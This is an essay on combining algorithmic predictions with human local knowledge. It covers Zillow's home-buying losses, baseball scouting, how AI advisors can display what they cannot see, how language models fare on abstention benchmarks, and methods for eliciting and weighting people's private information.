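If the company offers exactly the algorithm's estimate, it loses $10,000 on each house it buys, because the owner of the best one refuses. To make any money, it has to offer $270,000, and then it gets only the worst house. If it knew what each house was worth, it could offer each owner $10,000 less than that value and make $10,000 on each of the three.

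Real companies behave as if they know this. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found that Zillow and its rivals avoided the quarter of houses that were hardest to price from recorded features, and earned least on the hard-to-price houses they did trade. On average they paid 3.6 per cent less than other buyers paid for similar houses, which is roughly what sellers gave up for a quick sale. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the researchers, writes for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just over 5 per cent can be enough to attract the sellers of problem houses and ruin the business.

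A rough calculation from these figures suggests that adverse selection explains only about a quarter of Zillow's write-down. Suppose the algorithm's errors are bell-shaped with a typical size of 5 per cent, and owners accept offers up to 3.6 per cent below the true value. Zillow would then lose about 2 per cent per house by offering the algorithm's estimate. Its revenue that quarter was about $387,000 per home sold, so 2 per cent is just under $8,000. The write-down was about $31,000 per home it had bought.

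Investors suing Zillow have another explanation. The federal court in Seattle summarises their complaint in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022). They allege that Zillow was falling behind its target for buying homes and started a programme called Project Ketchup, and that managers added "overlays" that pushed offers well above the prices suggested by both the algorithm and the company's own pricing analysts. The alleged increases averaged 4 to 8 per cent, or about $15,000 to $31,000 on a $387,000 house. A later ruling, reprinted in a petition to the Supreme Court (Zillow Group, 2026), describes them as up to 7 per cent. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, so no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

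If the complaint against Zillow is true, the best-known recent failure of a pricing model resulted in large part from managers overruling the model. Zillow's pricing experts, who knew something about individual houses, used to adjust the model's estimate before the first offer. The complaint says that in February 2021 the company removed them from that step in some markets. Managers with a purchasing target then allegedly overruled both the model and the remaining analysts.

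The sellers' knowledge would have been valuable too, but they had no reason to share it. Sending inspectors to every house and waiting for their reports would have lost Zillow most of the demand, because sellers are paying for speed. Buchak and colleagues estimate that a buyer with perfect information but no speed would have almost no customers. Making lower offers or buying fewer houses would have been a better remedy.

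### The plans nobody writes about

Like Scott's cases, these four are well known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often local people are right. Suppose 1,000 organisations adopt data-driven plans. Staff object to 300 of them, for reasons unrelated to the plans' merits, and 100 plans fail. About 30 of the failures will have had an objector whom the managers ignored. A book about those 30 cases could be accurate, but its readers wouldn't learn about the other 270 objectors, who were wrong. To learn whether objections predict failure, one has to compare the failure rate of the 300 plans with that of the other 700, and in this example both rates are 10 per cent.

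New York's emergency services also had cases where the model was right and established practice was wrong. The city used to keep its ambulances at hospitals. A 1969 simulation showed that they would reach patients sooner if they waited near where most calls came from, and the city began stationing them at the kerb. The police divided patrol cars among precincts using a formula that weighted factors such as crime rates and arrests, until an analyst showed that it did not work the way commanders thought.

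The patrol-car model that replaced the formula was also flawed, because it assumed that each call needed one car, when more than 30 per cent of New York's calls needed several. After budget cuts in the late 1970s, the police noticed that real delays were much longer than the model predicted, and they asked Kolesar to revise it. His colleague Linda Green built a version that allowed for several cars, and 46 police departments received it. This episode is much less famous than the fires because there was no disaster. These accounts come from Green and Kolesar, who helped to create the field, so their choice of successes deserves suspicion, as does anyone else's choice of failures.

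Baseball provides better evidence, because clubs make hundreds of predictions about young players and later see many of the results. Clubs traditionally relied heavily on scouts, who travel to watch players in person, when deciding whom to sign. Michael Lewis's *Moneyball* (2003) describes how the Oakland Athletics used statistics to find good players whom other clubs undervalued. Many scouts cared too much about whether a player looked like an athlete and too little about how often he reached base on walks, which look unimpressive but help a team score. In 2002 Oakland won 103 games, as many as the New York Yankees, who spent about three times as much on salaries.

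*Moneyball* is also a selective account, and Oakland owed a good deal to three excellent starting pitchers who get little attention in the book. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the forecaster Nate Silver compared statistics with scouting more systematically. In 2006 his statistical system had ranked the 100 best prospects, and so had the magazine *Baseball America*, which used scouts' opinions as well as statistics. By the end of 2011, the players on Silver's list had been worth 546 wins to their clubs, and those on the magazine's list 630. One year's lists are weak evidence, but the scouts' opinions seem to have added information that was missing from young players' statistics.

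Baseball clubs came to treat scouts' opinions as data. A scout grades a teenager's throwing arm or running speed on a scale from 20 to 80, and the club can check how players with similar grades turned out and weight the grade accordingly. If a scout always overrates tall pitchers, the club can correct for that too. According to Silver, Oakland ended up spending more on scouting than before, and its general manager, Billy Beane, said the club's interest in statistics was the reason.

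## How should an AI advisor show what it cannot see?

Zillow's algorithm could be right on average and still overvalue the houses whose owners accepted its offers. A stated probability can fail in the same way. In the renewal example, a model that gives every customer an 86 per cent chance of renewing is perfectly calibrated, because 86 per cent of them do renew. Yet the figure is wrong for every customer, since 950 of the 1,000 have a 90 per cent chance and the 50 with a hidden problem have a 10 per cent chance.

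Better statistics won't fix this, because nothing in the model's data separates the two groups. The model's mean squared error is 0.86 × 0.14, or about 0.120. Someone who knew which 50 customers had a problem could get it down to 0.090, but a calibration test would not reveal that any improvement was possible. An account manager who has just heard about a customer's new finance director also needs to know whether the model has already allowed for the director, and he can't work that out from "86 per cent".

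Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, suggest that people can do better when an AI displays more confidence than it has, even if its real confidence was well calibrated. That would make sense if people discount good advice, as the radiologists did, because the exaggeration would offset the discount. But a manager who sees 95 per cent instead of 86 is probably less likely to mention the finance director. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose replacing exact scores with a few broad categories whose boundaries allow for people's biases. This avoids deceiving anyone, but all 1,000 customers would still get the same label.

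### The same weight for every product

A calibrated forecast would be enough if people followed it except when they had relevant information it lacked. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) tested whether they do. Participants in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's prediction for each. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving their own the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something useful and not closely enough when they didn't. This raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

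Suppose the stock-control system forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two parts, and the buyer forecasts 140 for each. For the first part she has seen a garage chain's contract, and 140 is correct. For the second she has only a feeling, and 100 is correct. If her own forecast gets weight w each time, her final figure for both parts is

w × 140 + (1 − w) × 100.

A weight of 0.5 gives 120, which is off by 20 units for both parts. A weight of 0.2 gives 108, which is off by 32 units for the first part and 8 for the second. For any weight between 0 and 1, the two errors add up to 40 units. She can eliminate both errors only by changing the weight from one part to the next.

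In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which inputs the algorithm used. This cut prediction error by 25 per cent, even though participants could not see how the algorithm combined those inputs. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information. This cut error by 34 per cent.

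The brake buyer expects 90 units a month from the sales history and thinks the garages will add 30, so her own forecast is 120. The system, using the same history, forecasts 100. Averaging the two gives 110, which allows only 10 units for the garages. The system probably forecasts better from the history than she does, but its 100 includes nothing for the garages, so under the third approach she should start from 100 and add 30, for a forecast of 130.

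That is right only if the system's data doesn't already reflect her news. If the garages have already bought a few of the parts to try them out, some of the 30 may be in the sales figures, and adding all 30 would count those sales twice. A list of the system's inputs helps her spot this, but it doesn't show how much to subtract. She must also judge whether the supplier is exaggerating.

### What could go on the screen

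A list of inputs is one of several ways an AI advisor could show what it cannot see. The table gives an example of each for a slow-selling brake part that the retailer would keep if it expected to sell at least 60 a month.

| Device | What the buyer might see |
|---|---|
| Inputs used and not used | Uses sales, prices and car registrations. Does not use calls, emails or contracts. |
| Date of the data | Sales up to last Sunday. |
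| Facts that would reverse the advice | Forecast: 40 a month. Keep the part if you know of at least 20 more. |
| Range | Nine times in ten, sales of parts like this fall between 25 and 55. |
| Warning | Few parts in the data have lost sales this quickly. |
| Handing over | No recommendation. Please decide. |

Nobody can list everything a model leaves out, so the designer has to choose which omissions to list. The retailer's log of past overrides is a good place to start. The list is harder to write for a language model, because the firm knows which files it gave the model but not which of them affected the answer, and the model also draws on general knowledge from its training.

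The date of the data is easy to show, and from it the buyer can see that a contract signed this morning isn't included. But a recent date can be falsely reassuring. Google Flu Trends had up-to-date searches, but the meaning of those searches had changed. It would have been more useful to show when somebody had last compared the estimates with the official figures, and how far apart they were.

The reversing fact lets the buyer compare the model's cut-off with her news. The system can work out the shortfall of 20 sales a month without any data on garages. She should speak up if she expects the garages to bring 30 extra sales a month, but not if she expects only five. If a language model supplies the reversing fact, though, somebody should check that it would change the advice by altering that fact and running the case again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines how language models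 explain denied requests, and its title implies that a model can give the correct reason for a denial but incorrect advice about how to reverse it.

The analyst calculates a range by taking the model's forecasts for past cases that weren't used to fit it and finding how wide a band around them would have contained nine outcomes in ten. For a diagnosis, the equivalent is a list of possible diseases long enough to include the right one nine times in ten. Ranges have the same weakness as calibrated probabilities. If 50 parts in 1,000 are about to gain a large customer, the ranges can be wrong for all 50, and for 50 others, and still meet the nine-in-ten target. A wide range is a sign that the recorded data is a poor guide, as it often is for new parts, but the data may be missing something even when the range is narrow.

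After the list of inputs, warnings about unusual cases have the best experimental support of these devices. In the experiments in *Warnings and Endorsements*, an AI's predictions needed larger adjustments when a case did not resemble its training data, but people's adjustments differed too little between familiar and unfamiliar cases. Participants who saw both kinds of case were 143 to 176 per cent further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only one kind. Warnings on unfamiliar cases reduced that distance by 35 per cent, "endorsements" on familiar ones by 28 per cent, and both together by 49 per cent. Warnings and endorsements also worked for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data.

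However, a system can detect an unusual case only from the facts it has. The brake part looks ordinary in the sales records, so the system would give the buyer an endorsement on the day of the phone call, and she might leave the forecast alone when she should change it. The system should therefore word its endorsement narrowly, for example, "The recorded facts about this part are typical."

### Highlighting a few facts

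An AI advisor could also make no recommendation and instead pick out the facts in a long file that the person most needs to see. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, work out how it should choose them. For yes-or-no facts that are unrelated to one another, the answer is to show the most surprising ones. If a fact is true of a share p of all cases, its surprise in a given case is

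(x − p)²,

where x is 1 if the fact is true of that case and 0 if it is not.

Suppose the account manager's screen has room for one fact about each customer. Half of all customers are based abroad, and 5 per cent have missed a payment. A fixed screen would always show where the customer is based, because that is harder to guess. The manager would then have to assume a 5 per cent chance of a missed payment for every customer, which gives an average squared error of about 0.048. A flexible screen would show a missed payment whenever there was one and the location otherwise. If both facts matter equally, the average squared error falls to about 0.015.

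A manager who knows how the flexible screen works can do even better. When the screen shows him a location, he can infer that the customer has not missed a payment. Guo and Spiess call such a reader sophisticated, and one who takes each fact at face value naive. Highlights designed for sophisticated readers can use the choice of fact almost as a code, but they can badly mislead naive readers, and the best such design is often too hard to compute. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers.

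Guo and Spiess tried their method in a simulation using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same ten every time. It even beat showing all 43 facts other than the price, because a true fact can mislead. For example, a jump in last month's sales may suggest growing demand when it came from one bulk order. The simulated readers knew how facts about homes usually go together, which real readers may not, and Guo and Spiess did not test the method on people.

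Because the highlighted facts come straight from the file, a language model that chose them could not invent one, though it could leave out something important. Highlighting also shows the buyer some of the evidence the system already has. That should make her less likely to count it twice, the mistake Amin and colleagues warn about. But the highlights can't include the phone call, because it isn't in the file.

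### When staff can see how the model works

Showing people how an AI advisor reaches its answers probably did harm in a field experiment at a large fashion company, described by DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade. Employees there decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of the decisions, they got recommendations from a simple rule, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they got them from a machine-learning model they could not easily follow. The model used 16 weeks of sales, along with information such as promotions and holidays.

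The employees overruled the simple rule more often than the other model. Even where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue. DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed 14 people at the company. They concluded that employees overestimated how well they understood the simple rule, and they call the result "overconfident troubleshooting". Employees often invented an explanation for how the inputs had led to the recommendation, then corrected for it. For instance, someone might decide that a low figure reflected one rainy week.

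The experiment can't show that simplicity alone caused the overrides. Employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, which made them more willing to accept it. And the three-week average didn't account for promotions, so an employee who knew one was coming had a good reason to override the average, but less reason to override the machine-learning model.

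Seeing how a model works can also lead people to correct it too little, rather than too often as they did at Tapestry. In the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey by the editors of *Management Science*, describes a more encouraging field experiment on loans by Wang and colleagues, in which people and an algorithm together did better than either alone, whether or not the people saw the algorithm's rationale. They gained most when they used contradictions in the algorithm's output as a reason to overrule it.

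These studies give firms more reason to list a model's inputs than to display its formula. A list prompts the buyer to think of facts the model lacks. If she sees the formula, she may instead reweigh the facts it already uses, which people generally do worse than models. Showing people their own record may also help. In an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, described in the same survey, the share of managers who left the hiring choice to an algorithm rose from 34 to 50 per cent when they learned how well they had done at hiring. Explaining the algorithm made little difference.

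### Handing the case over

Sometimes the best thing for a model to do is to pass the case to a person without answering it. Let m(x) be how often the model is right about cases with recorded data x, and h(x) how often the person is. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious and the person's time is free, the model should hand over when

h(x) > m(x).

A model can defer to people based on their past accuracy, even without access to the information they use. If buyers have usually predicted sales of new parts better than the model has, it can leave all forecasts for new parts to them.

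But the rule can't separate cases that look the same in the data. All 1,000 customers in the renewal example have the same x, so the model must hand over all of them or none. The careful manager, who raises false alarms on 2 per cent of ordinary customers, makes 877 correct predictions to the model's 860, so he should get them all. The jumpy manager makes 816, so he should get none. Even the careful manager has to review 1,000 customers to make 17 more correct predictions than the model. If each wrong prediction costs $1,000, a review is worth $17 on average, which would pay for only a few minutes of his time.

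The firm can estimate m(x) from past outcomes, but h(x) is harder to estimate. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) that the usual methods need a human prediction for every case, and true outcomes that don't depend on the people making those predictions. Many organisations have neither. Once a model handles the easy cases alone, the firm stops collecting human predictions on them, so it won't find out whether people would now do better. In medicine, the "true" diagnosis may be another doctor's opinion, and then h(x) partly measures how far doctors agree.

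A simpler policy is to hand a case to a person whenever the model is unsure. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that this worked well for fact-checking. The best policy in their study let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest, along with its prediction. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. The radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), recommends giving each case to a radiologist or to the AI, but rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI, unless radiologists can learn to weigh its predictions better.

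Automating a model's confident predictions works only when the model's data shows which cases are doubtful. In a broken-leg case the model is confident and wrong, so a firm with this policy would act on the prediction without asking anyone about the professor's leg.

An AI advisor can also give no advice on some cases while leaving every decision to the person. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested several kinds of advice in a simulated hiring task. Each participant made 25 decisions with help from a randomly chosen algorithm. The designers of the most successful algorithm assumed that people would follow its advice only when they were unsure, so they aimed the advice at those cases. People who had its help did better than people without help, and better than any of the algorithms alone. By comparison, McLaughlin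 and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles in which people with algorithms did better than both people alone and algorithms alone in only 16.

To design such advice, a firm needs records of decisions people made without help, to see where they go wrong. The approach should suit a buyer who is sure of her forecast because she has a signed contract, since she can ignore the system, but it helps less if she is sure because a supplier was persuasive.

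### Do language models notice a gap?

A language model might notice that it lacks a decisive fact and say so, but in 2025 most models were bad at this. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models questions that they should not have answered outright, such as incomplete questions or ones that rested on a false premise. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason step by step made them 24 per cent worse at declining, on average. Careful instructions helped but did not solve the problem. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that in another 2025 study, by Yang and colleagues, models silently assumed a value for a missing fact 41.1 per cent of the time.

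Newer models have mixed results. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested models on whether people were eligible for something, after removing one to four critical facts from some cases. The models did reasonably well on complete cases. On incomplete ones, where they should have said they could not decide, almost all were right less than 35 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on only 7 per cent of the cases with one missing fact. It declared people ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact. GPT-5.2 did best among the models without special help. It was right on about 70 per cent of the cases with four missing facts, but wrong on most of the incomplete cases overall.

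*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested models by cutting off the second half of a person's last message about their health. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest failure rate on open-ended questions, at 8 per cent. GPT-5.5 responded to one shortened message with a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression, without mentioning that important information might be missing. Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised that one message was incomplete but answered it anyway. Noticing a gap and declining to answer are separate skills, so *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures them separately.

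Models also vary in how much information they look for. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) counted the requests for information that 32 models made while working through medical cases. The averages ranged from 1.9 requests a round for Mistral 3.1 Medium to 7.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. A high count doesn't show that a model requested the right information.

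These failures may be partly fixable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a change in training helps. A second model can also help. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked models to find the legal authority a court had relied on when it was not among the options. Language models and "decision models", which give a probability for each option, were both unreliable alone, but pairing them halved the strongest language model's wrong citations. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are also well behind the latest models, so their scores may understate what an AI advisor can do now.

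Most of these tests remove a fact from a place where a careful reader would expect one. The brake part's file has no such gap, because a sales forecast looks complete without a supplier's phone call. To notice that something might be missing, the AI advisor would have to think of the kinds of outside events that could change the decision. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of military planning, comes closer to measuring this. Models got 72 per cent of the marks for identifying constraints, which the briefing usually stated, but only 31 per cent for identifying the information the commander would most need to find out. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) also found that models were much better at spotting contradictions in their instructions than at spotting missing information. If an AI advisor can't reliably name the missing facts, people still need to write a list for it.

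### The cost of another warning

If an AI advisor warned about every possible gap, people would soon stop reading the warnings. Hospitals face this problem with software that alerts doctors to dangerous prescriptions. The number of dangers that doctors catch is

real dangers flagged × share of alerts that doctors read.

Suppose a hospital's system produces 100 alerts a week, ten of them about real dangers. Doctors read 80 per cent of all alerts, so they catch eight of the dangers. The hospital then makes the system more sensitive, and it produces 300 alerts a week, 12 of them about real dangers. If doctors now read only half of the alerts, they catch six. To catch eight again, they would have to read 200 alerts a week instead of 80.

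People can ignore warnings even when they have no reason to doubt them. In a study by Ben-David and colleagues, an app warned bank customers when their accounts were about to run out of money. Many did nothing, although acting would have saved them a fee. More responded when the wording was simpler. The *Management Science* editors attribute this to limited attention, which is presumably even scarcer on a hospital ward.

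A warning that people read can also prompt them to overrule the model without good reason. In one product category at the car-parts retailer that FM Magazine describes, managers wrongly overrode the model in 38 per cent of decisions, and failed to step in when they might have improved on it in about 10 per cent. At that firm, a notice that made managers generally more willing to intervene could easily have done more harm than good. It is safer to state a fact that would reverse the recommendation, such as "keep the part if you know of at least 20 more sales a month", because a manager who knows of no such sales then has a reason to follow the recommendation.

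The notice "This forecast does not include conversations with the customer" is true of all 1,000 renewals but matters for only 50, so it belongs once at the top of the list, not beside every name. The firm can save individual warnings for cases where a small piece of news would change the decision. It can test a new warning by showing it on a random half of those cases, then comparing how many overrides there were in each half and how many of them were right.

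## How can an AI advisor draw out local knowledge and weigh it fairly?

An AI advisor that tells the buyer to "keep the part if you know of at least 20 more sales a month" relies on her to volunteer what she knows. It can also ask her. The wording and timing of the question affect how useful her answer is, and the advisor then has to decide how much to adjust the forecast.

### Asking for an adjustment

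An AI advisor that forecasts sales can ask a person with local knowledge how many units she expects to sell, or how far it should adjust its own forecast to allow for information that she has and it does not use. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong compared these two kinds of question in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), putting the answers into an algorithm that made the final prediction. In experiments with students and online workers, asking for the adjustment led to more accurate predictions.

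The buyer's forecast combines her news with her reading of the sales history. The system analyzes the history better than she does, so her errors in reading it only make the news harder to detect. Suppose news typically changes a part's sales by 20 units, and her reading of the history is typically off by 20. The table shows the typical error that remains if the system analyzes the history perfectly and gives her answer the best possible weight.

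| What the retailer asks for | Her estimate of the news is off by 10 | Her estimate of the news is off by 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| A forecast | 14.9 | 17.5 |
| An adjustment | 8.9 | 16.6 |

Asking her for the adjustment is better than asking for her forecast, but the advantage shrinks when she judges the news badly. It would disappear if she read the history without random error, because the retailer could then subtract the system's reading from her forecast to isolate the news. Ibrahim and colleagues prove both points in general.

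To answer well, she has to know what the system has already used, so the question should list the system's inputs. Otherwise she may count the same sales twice. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting research, lists double counting among the ways adjustments do harm.

When several buyers give forecasts, averaging them gives too much weight to information the buyers share and too little to what each knows privately (Palley and Satopää, 2023). Suppose five buyers have seen the same sales figures, which point to 100 units, and each also has separate news that is just as reliable. Each buyer averages the two. If their news points to 140 on average, their forecasts average 120. But the retailer has six equally reliable pieces of evidence, and their average is about 133.

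One remedy is to ask each buyer for her own forecast and the average forecast she expects from her colleagues. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) builds on this format. A buyer who knows nothing about her colleagues' news will guess that it agrees with her own forecast, so the five buyers expect an average of 110. From the actual average of 120 and the expected average of 110, the retailer can work out that the shared figures implied 100 and the buyers' news implied 140. This calculation depends on buyers weighing their evidence as assumed here, which real buyers will do only roughly.

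### Scores first, hunch last

In 1955 the Israeli army asked Daniel Kahneman, a 21-year-old lieutenant who later became a famous psychologist, to redesign its interviews of recruits. According to RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011), interviewers had chatted with each recruit for 15 minutes and then decided where to place them, which had worked very badly.

Kahneman picked six traits, wrote factual questions about each, and told the interviewers to score recruits on each trait separately. The army would then combine the scores. The interviewers nearly mutinied, and one told him, "You are turning us into robots," as he recalls in the Alliance for Decision Education's *Deciding, Fast and Slow*. As a compromise, he let them close their eyes after finishing all six ratings and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

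The new interview did much better than the old one. Kahneman told the writer and former poker player Annie Duke he was surprised that the closing intuition predicted as well as the average of the six ratings and "added new content" (Duke's *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*). If the intuition and the average each had a correlation of 0.3 with later performance, and they had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, adding them would raise the correlation with performance to about 0.35.

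This account is Kahneman's own recollection of work he did in his early twenties, and he gives no figures. It also seems to conflict with the study in Meehl's book, where readers of social-work interviews rated traits usefully but predicted clients' progress no better than chance. The difference may be that Kahneman's interviewers had to collect facts on all six traits before forming an overall view.

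A stock-control system could copy the method with little effort. It would first ask the buyer who told her the news, what that person had seen, how many garages were involved and when they would start. It would then ask for her overall feeling about the part. The last question lets her contribute tacit knowledge, and the retailer can later check whether her feelings predict anything.

### Before the forecast or after it

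If the buyer sees the system's forecast of 40 before she answers, her own figure may drift towards 40. Psychologists call this anchoring. In an experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated quantities after seeing some background information and an arbitrary number. When the number came first, their estimates covered on average 51 per cent of the distance from that number to the truth. When the background came first, they covered 68 per cent. (The effect size given in the paper is smaller than these averages imply, so the exact gap is doubtful.)

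Advice can also stop people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice withheld judgement less often, even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy. In one experiment, access to the advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points. For a retailer, "I don't know" is a useful answer because the system can then leave its forecast unchanged.

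Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Eleven saw an AI system's findings together with each X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's findings and could revise it. The table shows how often their final answers were right on the findings radiologists are least likely to disagree about.

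| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

With so few participants, the four-point difference in the second row could easily be chance. But the radiologists who saw the AI at once did follow it more, reporting 71 per cent of the problems it flagged, compared with 65 per cent in the other group.

Those who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, including only about one in twenty of those that disagreed with the AI. Since the AI was more accurate than they were, they should probably have changed more.

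People don't always stick firmly to their own estimates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made their own estimates gave them a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44 when they answered again. They relied more on the AI under time pressure.

A trial with 70 American doctors gives the best evidence for showing the AI's answer early. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave them written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs. Doctors scored 75 per cent with ordinary reference material, 82 per cent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 per cent when the AI answered first. The three-point difference between the AI groups could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the advantage of the AI answering first was clearer, at about nine points.

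Unlike most of the veterinary radiologists, the doctors who answered first were willing to revise their answers. After they consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The software may have helped by showing where the two opinions differed and criticising each diagnosis, whereas the radiologists saw only findings and confidence levels.

However, in both trials the person and the AI had essentially the same case in front of them, so the trials could not measure how much private information is lost when people anchor on the AI's answer. Anchoring does little harm if the AI judges a shared case better, but a buyer with news from a phone call has information the AI lacks. It seems safest to ask for her news first, then show her the forecast and ask whether it leaves anything out. Seeing a forecast of 40 might remind her of an order for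 50 that she forgot to mention.

### Language models as interviewers

Unlike a paper form with fixed questions, a language model can follow up on an answer, but it has to ask in the first place. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous question but rarely ask what the user meant. Giving them relevant documents made their answers more accurate but made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. An AI advisor connected to all of a retailer's files may therefore ask the retailer's buyers fewer questions.

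Asking about everything would be tiresome, so the advisor needs a way to choose its questions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant asks a clarifying question when the answer could improve the decision enough to justify the trouble. Shah and colleagues applied the same principle to radiologists.

If the retailer plans to drop a part, a question about new customers may be worth asking because the answer could lead it to keep the part. A sensible-sounding question about next month's price is not worth asking if the answer couldn't change the decision.

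People can also screen questions in advance. For *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on clarifying questions, researchers had GPT-5 write three candidate questions for each part of a decision. Two of the researchers then rated whether each question would draw out preferences that could affect that part.

There is less evidence that a model's questions improve people's final decisions. Much of the research is about working out what a user meant by an unclear request. For example, "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" could be a request for a translation or for the name of a flower. It is easier to find out what someone wants than what she knows about a garage chain, because she may not realise that her knowledge is relevant. In the simulated psychiatric consultations in *MentalHospital*, models interviewed patients less well than experts did.

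Some evidence suggests that models make good use of what people tell them. In a small study of trainee doctors, models diagnosed better when they received the doctors' pooled lists of possible diagnoses, according to the trade-press report *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*.

### Searching the notes

Sometimes the buyer has already written her news in an email or a note on an order, so nobody needs to ask for it. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search such text for facts that add information to an existing forecast. A summary, by contrast, would include whatever seems important, even if the forecast already reflects it.

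Their method first has a language model list the facts that appear across many notes, then mark which facts appear in which note. Using past outcomes, a statistical model estimates how much each fact would improve decisions made by someone who already has the forecast:

value of a fact = best result with forecast and fact − best result with forecast alone.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues then train the language model to report only facts that appear in the note and have enough of this extra value. In a test, they built a forecast that left out two signs of disease mentioned in radiology reports. The trained model identified the missing signs better than four other methods did.

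In an experiment, 232 participants judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, and always saw the verdict of one group of raters. They were right 49.8 per cent of the time with no further help, and 60.9 per cent of the time when they also saw facts extracted from the text. A direct prediction from a model trained on the same text did not help them (48.2 per cent), although in principle it contained more useful information. People may find a reason they can check easier to use than another number.

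"Right" here meant agreeing with the majority of all raters, so the task is quite different from forecasting sales. The method also discards facts that appear too rarely for it to estimate their value. This helps it avoid chance patterns, but it would also discard a fact like a broken leg. When two doctors reviewed its output on heart patients, one noticed that it had missed a patient's history of cardiac problems. A retailer would still need to ask its buyers about rare events, or have a language model with general knowledge look for such events in the notes.

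### Several rounds

During a conversation, the advisor's replies can also lead the person to give up a correct belief. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) measured this with a counting game in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*. Fifty people glimpsed a cluttered picture and guessed a range of three numbers for how many triangles, for example, it contained. An AI that had analysed a blurry copy replied with its own list of possible numbers. The participants then looked again, revised their guess, got a second list and gave a final answer.

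With one version of the AI, people whose range included the right number later abandoned it 5.1 per cent of the time when the AI's lists kept it and 35.3 per cent of the time when a list left it out. With another version, people who had missed the right number found it 35.8 per cent of the time when the AI's list included it and 6.4 per cent when it did not. Hard pictures probably explain part of these differences, since both people and AI do worse on them. But people also abandoned more right numbers when they were randomly assigned an AI that was allowed to leave those numbers out more often.

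Noorani and colleagues control these omissions by making the AI's list longer or shorter. A threshold decides how unlikely an answer that the person has proposed must be before the AI drops it. After each case, once the truth is known, the threshold changes by

η × (1 − ε) if the AI dropped a right answer, and −η × ε if it did not,

where ε is the share of cases in which the user will tolerate this mistake and η sets the speed of adjustment. If ε is 5 per cent, one mistake raises the threshold as much as 19 cases without one lower it, so over time the AI makes the mistake in no more than about 5 per cent of cases. A second threshold does the same for right answers that the person missed. The method needs to learn the truth after every case, which a retailer never does for parts it drops.

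### Whose word the model takes

An AI advisor that draws out local knowledge may still weigh it badly. In Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha's *Human aversion?* (2025), GPT-4 received two predictions, along with the size of each source's last error, and had to make a final one. It gave a prediction less weight when it was labeled as coming from a person, but only by about 1.5 points out of 100. If the two predictions were 40 units apart, this would change the final prediction by 0.6 units.

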